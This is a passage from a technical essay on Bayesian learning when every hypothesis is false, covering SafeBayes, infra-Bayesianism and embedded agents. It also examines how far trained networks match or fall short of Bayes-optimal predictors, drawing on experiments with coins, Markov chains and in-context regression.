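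If one hypothesis is nearer the truth, the posterior settles on it, but more slowly than if it were true. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates this with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. In the example with 0.3 and 0.7, suppose the coin's real bias is 0.6. After 50 flips there is a 6% chance that the posterior favours 0.3, compared with less than 0.1% if the real bias were 0.7. This delay does little harm with only two hypotheses, but in a large class it gives many bad hypotheses a chance to overtake the best one by luck.

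### When the posterior misses the nearest hypothesis

Grünwald and van Ommen, whose paper appeared in revised form in 2017, show that this can happen in ordinary linear regression. The learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 inputs. It considers models that use only the first few inputs as well as models that use all of them, and every model assumes random noise of constant size. In reality,

Y = 0.1·(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

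but the noise is not constant. For about half of the data points, chosen at random, all the inputs and Y are exactly zero. The other half have noise with a variance of 1/20.

The class contains a very good approximation, with the right four coefficients and the average noise variance, 1/40. It is the nearest to the truth in KL divergence, has the lowest squared error, and correctly estimates its own average error. The exact points lie on the true regression line, so they look harmless.

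Yet as data accumulated, the posterior moved towards models with more and more inputs. Up to 100 data points, the learner's squared error was about three times that of the best approximation, and it overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when there were 100 possible inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many inputs it would never recover. They have not proved this for regression, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a permanent failure of the same kind for a more artificial classification problem. When the noise really was constant, the same learner did very well, and extra inputs made no difference.

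The learner's log loss stayed low throughout. A bound like the ln 2 above still applies, and here it limits the total excess over the best approximation to roughly 3 ln n nats, or about 14 after 100 points. For any single model in the class, low log loss would imply low squared error, but the Bayesian forecast averages many models and can behave unlike any of them. Regression lines that nearly agree at the origin spread out away from it, so their averaged forecast is narrow where the data are exact and wide where they are noisy. No model with constant noise can do that. The average can therefore have a lower log loss than the best approximation even when the individual lines are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The fair coin is a simple case, since the average of 0.3 and 0.7 predicts it better than either.

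### Slower learning and other losses

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

A rate of η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. A lower rate can help if, for example, a clerk records every coin flip twice. At η = 1, a learner that treats the entries as independent flips gets a posterior that is too narrow by a factor of √2. At η = 1/2, each flip counts once, and the posterior has the right width.

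In most problems nobody knows the right learning rate in advance. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and, before updating on each data point, records the expected log loss on that point of a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then chooses the rate with the lowest total. Standard Bayesian methods instead score the posterior's averaged forecast, which leads to a rate near 1 because that forecast can have a low log loss even when the hypotheses in it predict badly.

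In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves and 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4. In the main experiments, SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. It needed about twice as many points to reach a given accuracy with the wrong model as with the correct one, which is reasonable when half of the points carry little information.

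SafeBayes would not solve the problem for the learner with two coin hypotheses. A learning rate of 0.01 would typically keep the log-odds within about one nat of zero for 10,000 flips, so the forecasts would stay much closer to 1/2 than under ordinary Bayes. But SafeBayes chooses the rate by the log loss of a single draw from the posterior. The expected excess loss is 0.087 nats per flip whichever hypothesis is drawn, so a low rate has no advantage on average. Grünwald and van Ommen consider ordinary Bayes "just fine" for someone who cares only about log loss. The coin example shows that this holds relative to the best single hypothesis, not the best way of combining hypotheses.

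Later work on generalised Bayes, which Jewson reviews, also changes the loss. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

(average log loss of q's hypotheses on the data) + KL(q‖prior).

This formula does not refer to a true hypothesis, so it justifies Bayesian updating with a false model for anyone who accepts log loss as the measure of fit. Others can substitute a different loss. Under squared error, for example, the weather forecasts of hypothesis A have an expected excess of 0.00015 and those of B 0.084, so the posterior would settle on A. Many of these losses lead to the same hypothesis when the model is correct, though less efficiently than log loss, but they lead to different ones when it is wrong, so the designer has to decide which kind of error matters.

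A substitute loss also has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the favoured hypothesis unchanged but makes the posterior more confident, so the learning rate must be calibrated separately. Jewson notes that a single rate cannot in general give the right uncertainty for every parameter.

### Agents smaller than their environment

A statistician with a bad model can often enlarge it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency*, the series that includes the essay *Embedded World-Models*, that an agent inside its environment can't always do this. The environment contains the agent, so an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent and of the model the agent is using. Self-reference adds a logical difficulty, because an agent that could read off a prediction of its own next action could make the prediction false by doing the opposite.

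A small agent may be able to represent a very large world exactly, because a short program can generate one. For example, the agent might store the true laws of physics and a simple starting state. But to update by Bayes' rule, it must also compute the probability that this hypothesis gives to its observations, which could take more resources than it has. The qualification "in general" is therefore right. Some small agents can represent some large environments exactly, but nobody designing an agent for the real world can count on it.

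Theorists have made progress on self-reference. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of strategies in which each player gives positive probability to the others' Bayes-optimal strategies. The construction uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and avoids contradictions by randomizing some answers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle for agents that predict a universe containing themselves. A grain of truth is therefore logically possible even for agents that model each other. But the strategies are only limit-computable. A computer can approximate them ever more closely, with no general way to tell when the approximation is close enough, so the practical problem of size remains.

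### Sets of distributions and worst cases

Infra-Bayesianism drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the environment completely. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says it was made to solve the problem of non-realizability in reinforcement learning. It draws on imprecise probability, in which a belief is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) states the usual decision rule, which is to choose the action with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set.

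Suppose an agent believes only that the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It will pay at most 30 for a ticket worth 100 if the ball is red, and at most 30 for a ticket worth 100 if it is not. If each ticket costs 50, it buys neither, whereas a Bayesian with any single probability for red would buy at least one. The agent's set of probabilities is convex, so it includes 0.5, and the fair coin on which the learner with two hypotheses failed is consistent with this belief.

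An infra-Bayesian agent has a class of such partial hypotheses, called laws. A law might require every even-numbered observation to be 1 and leave the others open. The agent prepares for an adversary who knows its policy and chooses the worst outcomes that the law permits. Its regret under a law is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve. If the agent has low regret under every law in the class and the environment obeys one of them, the agent's loss is at most slightly above the lowest worst-case loss for that law. This holds even if the true environment is not in the class, as long as it obeys a law that is. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports that agents can achieve low regret for laws with finitely many states, provided that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

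The essay gives an example in which such a law helps. Observations are bad at every position not divisible by a square such as 4 or 9, and good at all others, so about 61% are bad. The class has no law for this exact pattern, but it has one that makes every fourth and every ninth observation good and leaves the rest open. Under this law, an adversary could make 67% of observations bad. If a policy takes a bad action whenever it sees the exact pattern, the adversary would give up the extra 6 percentage points and produce that pattern to trigger the mistake at every turn, unless the mistake did very little harm. The policy therefore has high regret, and the guarantee rules it out.

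Even so, the essay concludes that the provable guarantees are "pretty weak". Its example is the policy that takes a bad action for as long as the observations alternate, in a case where the class contains only laws that restrict each observation separately and a bad observation is at least twice as bad as the bad action. An adversary able to produce the alternation could do more damage by making every observation bad, so the flaw hardly affects the worst case and the policy still meets the guarantees. In an environment that really does alternate, the agent can therefore repeat its mistake forever, because half of its observations are better than it had prepared for. The essay compares this to a person who knows that a hot stove burns but touches it after some unexplained good luck.

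The author argues that laws limiting how bad the unmodelled part of the world can be on average also fail to solve the problem. Ever longer runs of bad luck would violate any limit over a fixed period, and an agent could not test a limit over its whole lifetime until much of that lifetime had passed.

A reply beneath the essay argues that touching the stove is exploration, which any learner needs. The essay's author objects that the agent has already learned that the stove burns. In a further reply, a commenter concedes that low regret alone does not rule out touching it, but argues that a natural low-regret algorithm would follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, and so would touch the stove only if that hypothesis made it worthwhile. They then discuss stronger requirements that would exclude such behaviour, but the commenter withdraws the main proposal after finding that two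 true laws can call for incompatible policies. The replies suggest that sensible algorithms are unlikely to fail in this way, but they do not prove it.

More recent papers extend the worst-case theory. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) bounds the regret of agents with imprecise beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares implemented agents in finite settings. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the learner has to discover the credal set from experience, and its regret is again relative to the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. The essay's objection concerns environments more favorable than the worst case, where a learner can meet such a guarantee and still make avoidable mistakes.

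## Why a suboptimal learner is harder to interpret than an optimal one

If a trained network reaches the optimum, we know its forecasts without examining it, because the task distribution determines them. We can also calculate in advance how a Bayesian learner will fail when all its hypotheses are false, because it still follows a known rule. A trained network that falls short of the optimum follows no rule that anybody wrote down, so we can't work out its forecasts in either of these ways.

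### What the task distribution determines

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist Herbert Simon (1996) described this as a general feature of things adapted to a purpose. We can often predict what a well-adapted system will do from its goal and surroundings alone. For example, an economist can work out how a profit-maximising firm will respond to a sales tax without knowing how the firm makes decisions. In the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon gives the example of an ant taking an irregular path home across a beach. The path is complicated because the beach is, and another small creature with the same home might take much the same route.

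Feder and Urbanke (*Learning Source Structure*, 2026) tested how well this works for transformers. They calculated the Bayes-optimal predictors for several families of random sources, using only each family and its prior, and compared them with trained networks. One transformer was trained on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins of every bias. Over 256 flips of coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the exact Bayesian predictors for these two priors differ in total loss by 2.290 bits, and the two transformers differed by 2.293 bits.

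The calculations also held for sequences unlike those in training. In one family, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of states from two independent random processes. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols so the pairs no longer matched the processes. The optimal predictor for the training family cannot represent a scrambled source, however long the sequence. For one group of sources, they calculated that this predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the source. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor was losing 2.299 bits more and the transformer 2.309. They caution that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", so the result describes the transformer's predictions but not how it computes them.

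### What else determines a suboptimal predictor

In another of their experiments, the table that assigns symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, so the network had to work out the pairing afresh each time. After 1,024 symbols, the optimal predictor was losing 0.038 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the source. By the same measure, two transformers with two layers each were losing 0.143 and 0.134 bits, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Transformers with eight layers and more training came down to 0.040 bits.

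The figure of 0.038 follows from the task distribution, but a two-layer network's result near 0.14 also depends on the architecture and the training. Even given the results, the cause is uncertain, because Feder and Urbanke changed the size of the network, the amount of training and the training schedule together. The small networks may have ignored the pairs, or they may have used them badly and arrived at a similar loss.

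According to Simon, when a design meets its goal only approximately, the properties of the inner system "show through". A bridge in ordinary use is just a level surface for vehicles, and we learn about its materials only when we overload it. We can therefore learn about a system's insides from its failures, but mainly about whichever part gave way. To predict failures, we would need to know the materials.

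For a neural network, the relevant details include the sample of tasks and the moment when training stops. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one. They compared the transformers' forecasts with those of four Bayesian predictors. Two identify which training chain produced the sequence, and the other two estimate the statistics of the sequence directly, which also works for new chains. Within each pair, one uses only how often each state occurs, and the other uses how often each state follows another.

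Early in training, nearly all the networks were closest to the predictor that estimates how often each state occurs. With few training chains, they then learned to identify the chains. With many, they switched abruptly to estimating how often one state follows another. With an intermediate number, they made this switch but later reversed it, ending up with a predictor that recognised only the training chains. These networks therefore handled new chains well in the middle of training but not at the end.

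The solution a network reaches depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, as well as on the training data and architecture. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks to classify three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one version after another. Networks trained with an optimiser called Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with two more common optimisers. They also used fewer dimensions to represent the digits, even when they started from the same weights. Yu (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, similarly found that two kinds of optimiser led to different kinds of solution, even when early stopping ensured that both did adequately on test data. Neither result concerns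 Bayesian prediction directly.

### How little a small excess loss tells us

These details can still matter when a network is nearly optimal. Its excess loss is an average over histories, so after any one history the KL divergence between its forecast and the optimal one can be as large as the excess loss divided by the probability of that history. A network with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per sequence might make one slight mistake in every sequence, such as forecasting 0.57 for a fair coin. Or it might be perfect except in a context that comes up once in 1,000 sequences, where its forecast diverges from the optimal one by 10 nats. If the optimal predictor gives the next symbol a probability of almost 1 in that context, the network might give it a probability of 1 in 22,000.

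The average limits how common large errors are. With an excess of 0.01 nats, the divergences can add up to more than 1 nat in at most 1% of sequences. But the average doesn't identify those sequences, and it doesn't constrain forecasts in contexts that never occur.

Consider two learners that follow Laplace's formula except after ten strictly alternating flips that start with heads. The correct forecast for the next flip is 1/2, but one learner gives heads a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. Each learner's expected loss on that flip is 1.61 nats above the optimum. Those ten flips come up in only one of every 2,772 sequences, so the average excess is only 0.0006 nats. On the device that alternates forever, the next flip is heads, and the loss is 0.01 nats for the first learner and 4.6 for the second. Both have the same average loss in training, so measuring it can't tell us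 which learner we have.

The transformer's success on scrambled symbols is a real finding. Its low training loss did not guarantee this success, because scrambled sequences of that length would almost never appear in training.

Low loss doesn't guarantee similar internals. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) conjectures that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It connects this to the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that good performance alone cannot ensure this.

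Language models and similar networks turn each input into one vector and each possible output into another, and give higher probability to outputs whose vectors align with the input's. A theorem shows that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, then under a mild condition their vectors are the same up to a linear transformation. Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee even roughly similar vectors. Nielsen and colleagues take one network and exchange the positions of its output vectors, moving the input vectors along with them. Each input vector still points towards the correct output, but different outputs are now neighbours. As the output vectors get longer, both networks become almost certain of the correct output and the KL divergence between them approaches zero, while their internal arrangements remain as different as before. Their predictions differ in the tiny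 probabilities of wrong outputs, which barely affect the divergence.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a related example in which two networks have identical input vectors and a divergence of only about 0.002, but dissimilar output vectors. These are constructed cases, and training might rarely produce anything like them. Nielsen and colleagues did find dissimilar representations among image classifiers that performed about equally well, but in their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. Large networks may therefore still tend to converge. Even then, similar representations may not mean similar behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that models with similar representations can still differ in their reasoning.

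### A learner that remembers one flip

A very small learner shows the problem of interpretation without any uncertainty about its forecasts. Suppose it trains on the machine with coins of every bias, but can remember only the most recent flip. Before the first flip, its best forecast is 1/2. After a head, the best forecast is the probability of two heads in a row divided by the probability of one:

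E[θ²] / E[θ] = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

The same holds for tails, so the best rule is to assign probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last flip. The rule is the same at every point in the sequence because the flips are exchangeable.

On the first two flips this rule agrees with Laplace's formula, so it is optimal. After that it falls behind. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's formula gives a probability of 11/12 for another head, but the learner still gives 2/3. Its average loss from the second flip onwards is

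−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) ≈ 0.637 nats.

The estimate of a predictor that counts all the flips converges to the bias θ, and its loss per flip approaches −θ ln θ − (1−θ) ln(1−θ), which averages exactly 1/2 nat over all biases. The learner's long-run excess loss is therefore about 0.137 nats per flip, compared with 0.193 for a learner with no memory.

The same rule is exactly optimal for a different source, a Markov chain that starts with heads or tails at random and then repeats its last outcome with probability 2/3. The learner's forecasts are the true probabilities for this chain, so its excess loss is zero. Laplace's formula would do worse, because its forecast would settle near 1/2, with an excess loss of about 0.057 nats per flip.

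No prior over coins produces the learner's forecasts. The rule gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. A coin of bias θ gives θ²(1−θ) to both sequences, so any mixture of coins gives them equal probability.

We have assumed that the learner keeps the latest flip, but it would do just as well if it kept the first one. A later flip matches the first with probability 2/3 too, so the average loss is the same. But the two learners make different forecasts whenever the first and latest flips differ, which is a third of the time in the long run. So the best predictor with one flip of memory is not unique, whereas the Bayes-optimal predictor is.

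Predicting what a memory-limited learner will do also requires knowing the exact form of the limit, not just roughly how much the learner can store. *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2022) studies machines that estimate a coin's bias with a fixed number of internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. A machine with three such states could use them as a counter that goes up on heads and down on tails, stopping at either end. With the best forecast for each state, its long-run excess loss is about 0.102 nats per flip. Remembering the last two flips takes four states but leaves a slightly larger excess of 0.106.

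### Four readings of the same rule

What does the learner with one flip of memory have a model of? There are at least four reasonable answers.

The learner may have a flawed model of coins. On this reading, its forecast of 2/3 after one flip matches a correct coin model's, but it then loses count, so its forecast after ten heads is a mistake.

The learner may have a correct model of a different environment, the Markov chain. If so, its forecast after ten heads is correct for that chain, and the learner is in the wrong environment.

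The learner may be making the best use of a memory that holds only one flip. If so, its forecast is the best it can make without access to the other nine heads, and doesn't indicate faulty reasoning or a false belief.

The learner may instead have only a habit of repeating, which links the last symbol to a number. Coins and chains would then help explain how the habit arose, but the learner would have no model of either.

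All four readings give the same forecast after every possible sequence, so no test using flips alone can separate them. They come apart when something else changes. Suppose we give the learner two flips of memory and retrain it on the same coins. The best forecast for heads is now

- after two heads, E[θ³] / E[θ²] = (1/4) ÷ (1/3) = 3/4;
- after tails and then heads, E[θ²(1−θ)] / E[θ(1−θ)] = (1/12) ÷ (1/6) = 1/2.

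The reading based on limited memory predicts both numbers in advance. The flawed coin model predicts them too if we also assume that the learner now loses all but two flips. The Markov chain gives no reason to expect a change, since a second flip adds no information about a chain. Its defenders can assign the retrained learner a new, more complicated chain, but only after seeing the result. The habit reading predicts no number. Because retraining produces a new learner, this test shows which description best predicts the outcome of training and is only indirect evidence about the original learner.

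Another test would leave the weights alone and look in the network for answers to other questions, such as the chance of at least 60 heads in the next 100 flips. That chance is about 41% if the flips come from a random coin in the machine and about 9% if they come from the Markov chain. A network with a real model of coins might contain information from which we could read off the 41% figure. Our one-flip learner contains only its single forecast, so the question may have no answer for it.

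A real network can fall short of the optimum for several reasons at once. Mikulik and colleagues replaced their recurrent networks with networks whose input was a fixed window of recent observations. Very short windows greatly reduced performance. On some tasks, extending the window to the whole episode almost restored it, as we would expect if limited memory were the cause. On others, performance levelled off at a lower value. These networks had access to every observation, so something else must have caused the remaining shortfall.

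### An ambiguity that optimal predictors share

Some of this uncertainty would remain even if the learner were optimal. Suppose a second machine has only two kinds of coin, in equal numbers, with biases of about 0.211 and 0.789 (exactly 1/2 ± 1/√12). Sequences of three flips can't distinguish it from the machine with every bias, because the averages of θ, θ² and θ³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for both. Either prior could therefore describe an optimal predictor trained on three-flip sequences. The priors first disagree on the fourth flip. After three heads, the uniform prior gives a probability of 4/5 for another head, and the two-coin prior gives 7/9.

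Longer sequences reduce this ambiguity. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a randomly chosen distribution. For coins, the long-run frequency of heads then reveals the bias, so the forecasts for all possible sequences determine the prior. But if we compare only some of the forecasts, different priors can look the same. The paper illustrates this with two differently shaped priors for a regression problem, and proposes a way to recover a network's implicit prior from sequences it generates.

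Even complete agreement on the forecasts does not show that the hidden variable is real. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After r reds in n draws, the probability that the next ball is red is (r+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's formula. Every sequence of colours has the same probability as the corresponding sequence of heads and tails from the first machine, but the urn has no fixed bias because its contents change with every draw. A predictor that is optimal for the coins is therefore also optimal for the urn, and its forecasts give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

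This ambiguity is relatively harmless for prediction. Whether we describe the optimal predictor in terms of coins or urns, we expect the same forecasts, and we can calculate them from the task distribution. With a suboptimal network, we usually do not know the forecasts for inputs that nobody has tested, and different descriptions lead us to expect different ones. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as an error. The forecast of 2/3 after ten heads is a mistake if the learner has a model of coins, but correct if it has a model of the chain. (If the learner also acts, its mistaken beliefs can look like unusual goals.)

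### Four views of suboptimal learners

Each reading of the one-flip rule corresponds to a general view of what a suboptimal network has learned. The first is that the network is the optimal predictor with errors. The task distribution then remains the best guide to its behaviour, and we need to explain where the errors fall. The second is that the network is optimal for a different prior, so its apparent errors follow from consistent but inaccurate assumptions about which tasks are likely. The third is that it is the best predictor its limits allow, so we can predict its forecasts if we can describe its memory, computing power and training precisely enough. The fourth is that it has no single coherent model, only a collection of heuristics that work well enough on the training data, so a description that fits one part of its behaviour may fail for another.

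## First view: the learner is the optimal predictor with errors

On the first view, we can describe a trained network as the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training tasks plus a measured gap between that predictor's forecasts and the network's. The argument starts from Ortega and colleagues' result that only one set of forecasts minimizes expected log loss. Networks with different architectures and starting weights may fall short in different ways, but training pushes them all towards those forecasts. As architectures and training methods improve, the gap should shrink and the description should become more accurate.

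*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes using meta-trained networks in place of Bayesian models of human learning. In its example, a biologist finds three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long. Species averages vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The Bayes-optimal forecast for the next insect's length is 13.8 cm, slightly below the sample average of 14.3 cm because most species are smaller. A recurrent network trained on simulated species made almost the same forecasts as exact Bayesian inference.

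They write that, for this use, "only the fully converged model is of interest". They are not very worried about realizability, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theorem guaranteeing that training finds the optimum, but say that in practice it often comes close. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) gives a reason to study networks that have not converged. Developers have limited time and computing power, so they will probably deploy systems that fall short of the optimum, usually without knowing how far short.

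### Comparing networks with exact solutions

Mikulik and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence that the gap can be very small. They trained ten LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, from different random starting weights on each of 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice or one of two kinds of random number. The other four were bandit tasks, in which the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

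On the prediction tasks, they gave a network and the Bayesian predictor the same observations and summed the KL divergences between their forecasts over each episode. On the bandit tasks, they compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents. The ten runs differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour, as the first view predicts. Forecasts at some points in the episode became nearly optimal before others, so if training stops early, the remaining errors are mostly at the points that improve later.

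Genewein and colleagues used a harder task, a coin whose bias changes at unknown moments. The optimal predictor has to weigh many possible sets of switching times, but for some priors an efficient exact algorithm exists. One of these priors puts a switch in the middle of the sequence with probability 1/2, then applies the same rule to each half, recursively. Genewein and colleagues trained several architectures on sequences of 256 flips, with ten random starts each. The best run of almost every architecture came close to the exact algorithm, though simple recurrent networks did slightly worse, and typical runs were less reliable. If an architecture's best run is nearly optimal, nearly optimal weights exist for it, so its other runs fell short because of training. With a second prior over switching times, every run of every architecture matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly.

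### Can one machine simulate the other?

Two predictors can make the same forecasts by different methods. To compare the methods, Mikulik and colleagues treated both the network and the Bayesian predictor as state machines. A state machine updates an internal state after each observation and uses it to make a forecast. For coin flips, the Bayesian predictor's state is just the numbers of heads and tails so far.

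Machine M simulates machine N if there is a way to translate every state of N into a state of M that meets two conditions:

- **Transitions:** if both machines receive the same further observations, the translation of N's new state is M's new state.
- **Outputs:** N's forecast in any state is the same as M's forecast in the translated state.

Suppose a network has one internal state after heads-tails-heads and another after tails-heads-heads. The Bayesian machine is in the same state after both sequences, because each has two heads and one tail. We can translate both network states into this Bayesian state, so the Bayesian machine can simulate the network. But we can't translate in the other direction, because one Bayesian state would have to correspond to two network states.

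Real networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues tested for approximate simulation. They reduced each network's memory to the few directions in which it varied most, trained a second network to translate the states, and measured the errors on 500 new episodes. The Bayesian machines simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayesian machines accurately. They suggest this is probably because the networks had not fully learned to ignore the order of observations and so kept more information than they needed. The method may also have contributed, because to insert a Bayesian state into a network, they had to set all the other directions of its memory to their average values, and those directions accounted for 3% to 12% of the variation.

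The successful direction is weaker evidence of Bayesian computation than it may seem. A coin predictor with exactly optimal forecasts must distinguish any two histories with different counts, because they will eventually require different forecasts. We can therefore always translate its states into counts. Under the exact definition, the Bayesian machine would simulate even a predictor that stored the whole sequence and looked up each forecast in a table. The approximate test also shows that the translation is fairly simple. But on the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks translated well too. Mikulik and colleagues suggest this is because large random networks tend to keep all histories distinct. The result is therefore stronger evidence that trained networks make nearly optimal forecasts than that they compute those forecasts as a Bayesian would.

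### When the optimum is out of reach

Realizability fails for the networks that Mikulik and colleagues limited to a short window of recent observations. For the uniform coin, we can calculate the effect of such a limit. The best forecast from the last k flips is Laplace's formula applied to those flips alone. Because the flips are exchangeable, the expected loss stops falling once the window is full. Over an episode of 20 flips, the excess loss is:

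| Flips remembered | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 19 | 0 |

The results followed this pattern on the three-sided dice and on one of the tasks with normally distributed numbers. On some other tasks, a gap remained even with a full window.

The theorem of Genewein and colleagues implies that training cannot close the gap for a predictor with no memory. For example, if the prior includes coins of bias 0.3 and 0.7, the Bayesian mixture's forecasts approach 0.3 on the first coin and 0.7 on the second. A memoryless predictor must give the same forecast for both coins at any given position, so it will be off by at least 0.2 for one of them. This is true even if the network could learn either coin perfectly when trained on that coin alone. The first view can still describe such a predictor as the optimum plus a gap, but only a change of architecture would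 remove the gap.

### What determines the size of the gap

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse the gap under squared error. Let f be the quantity to be predicted, D the examples seen so far, B(D) the Bayes-optimal forecast, which is the average of f under the posterior, and M(D) the network's forecast. Then

E[(f − M)²] = E[(M − B)²] + E[Var(f | D)].

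The cross term is zero because, given the examples, f equals B on average. Wakayama and Suzuki call the first term the Bayes gap and the second the posterior variance. Better training can reduce only the Bayes gap, because the posterior variance is uncertainty about the task itself, which only more examples can reduce.

For instance, suppose a predictor always estimates the bias of the uniform coin as 1/2. Its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. After four flips, the posterior variance is 1/36, or 0.028, so the Bayes gap is 0.056. After ten flips, the posterior variance falls to 0.014 and the gap grows to 0.069, because there is more evidence that the unchanged forecast does not use.

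They also prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap for regression tasks, where the network learns from examples of inputs and outputs. It applies to a simplified transformer that gives all earlier examples equal weight and summarises them with m features. If training uses N sequences of p examples each, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

Bayes gap ≲ m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

Here d is the number of inputs plus one for the output, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the optimal forecast depends on the examples. The first term is approximation error, which falls as the number of features, m, increases. The other two are estimation error, which falls with more training data but rises with more features. With the best m, the first two terms shrink in proportion to (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)). When α = 1, halving them takes four times as much data with a single input and 2,048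 times as much with 19 inputs.

In experiments with a standard transformer, the gap generally fell as either N or p increased. A formula based on both explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas based on only one explained 3% or less. The theorem assumes that training finds the weights that best fit the data, so it has no term for optimisation error. It shows that the gap closes if training succeeds, an assumption that Ortega and colleagues called very strong.

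### Does the gap shrink in practice?

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks of three sizes on sequences in which the number of past symbols that affect the next one varies. An exact Bayesian algorithm exists for these sources. Larger networks did better in every architecture they tested, and the largest transformers matched the exact algorithm.

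Feder and Urbanke found the same trend on sources where the optimal predictor must combine evidence from different contexts. When each symbol stood for a pair of states and the pairing was fixed, the largest gap for a two-layer transformer was 0.124 bits per symbol. Four-layer transformers trained on the same number of sequences reduced the gap to 0.044 and 0.049 bits in two runs. In another family of sources, each symbol had its own next-symbol probabilities, but these all reflected a hidden preference for certain symbols. Eight-layer transformers with more training stayed within 0.007 bits of the exact predictor over the first 64 symbols.

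*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) provides the clearest exception. A "wind tunnel" is a small artificial environment in which researchers can calculate the exact posterior. In most of the tests, a hidden function maps 16 symbols one-to-one onto themselves. Half of the time the function comes from a special class, and otherwise it can be any of the roughly 21 trillion such mappings. The network receives examples and must predict the output for a new input, so it needs to infer both the class and the function.

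One special class contains the 16 rotations, which add a fixed number to every input and wrap around after 15. The first example always fits some rotation. In an arbitrary mapping, the second example has only a 1 in 15 chance of fitting the same rotation, so if it does fit, the probability of a rotation rises from 1/2 to 15/16. After three matching examples, the probability is 99.5%.

Dalal and colleagues measured the networks' errors by comparing the entropy of each forecast, a measure of its uncertainty, with that of the exact Bayesian forecast. On rotations of ordinary numbers, a network with 2.8 million weights had an average error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million weights had an average error of 0.005 bits. On mappings that swap symbols in pairs, the smaller network's error was only 0.011 bits with numbers and 0.009 bits with arbitrary symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence.

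Results were very different for rotations whose symbols changed between sequences. Each sequence began with a list giving the order of the symbols, so the network had all the information it needed. The small network's error was 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger still had an error of 1.17 bits. Training a medium-sized network for 500,000 steps brought no improvement after the first 10,000. When the arbitrary symbols kept the same meanings throughout training, the error fell to 0.009 bits. A separate network learned to read the list perfectly, but one trained to read it and then add a number was right only 18.6% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. The difficulty therefore seems to be combining the two steps.

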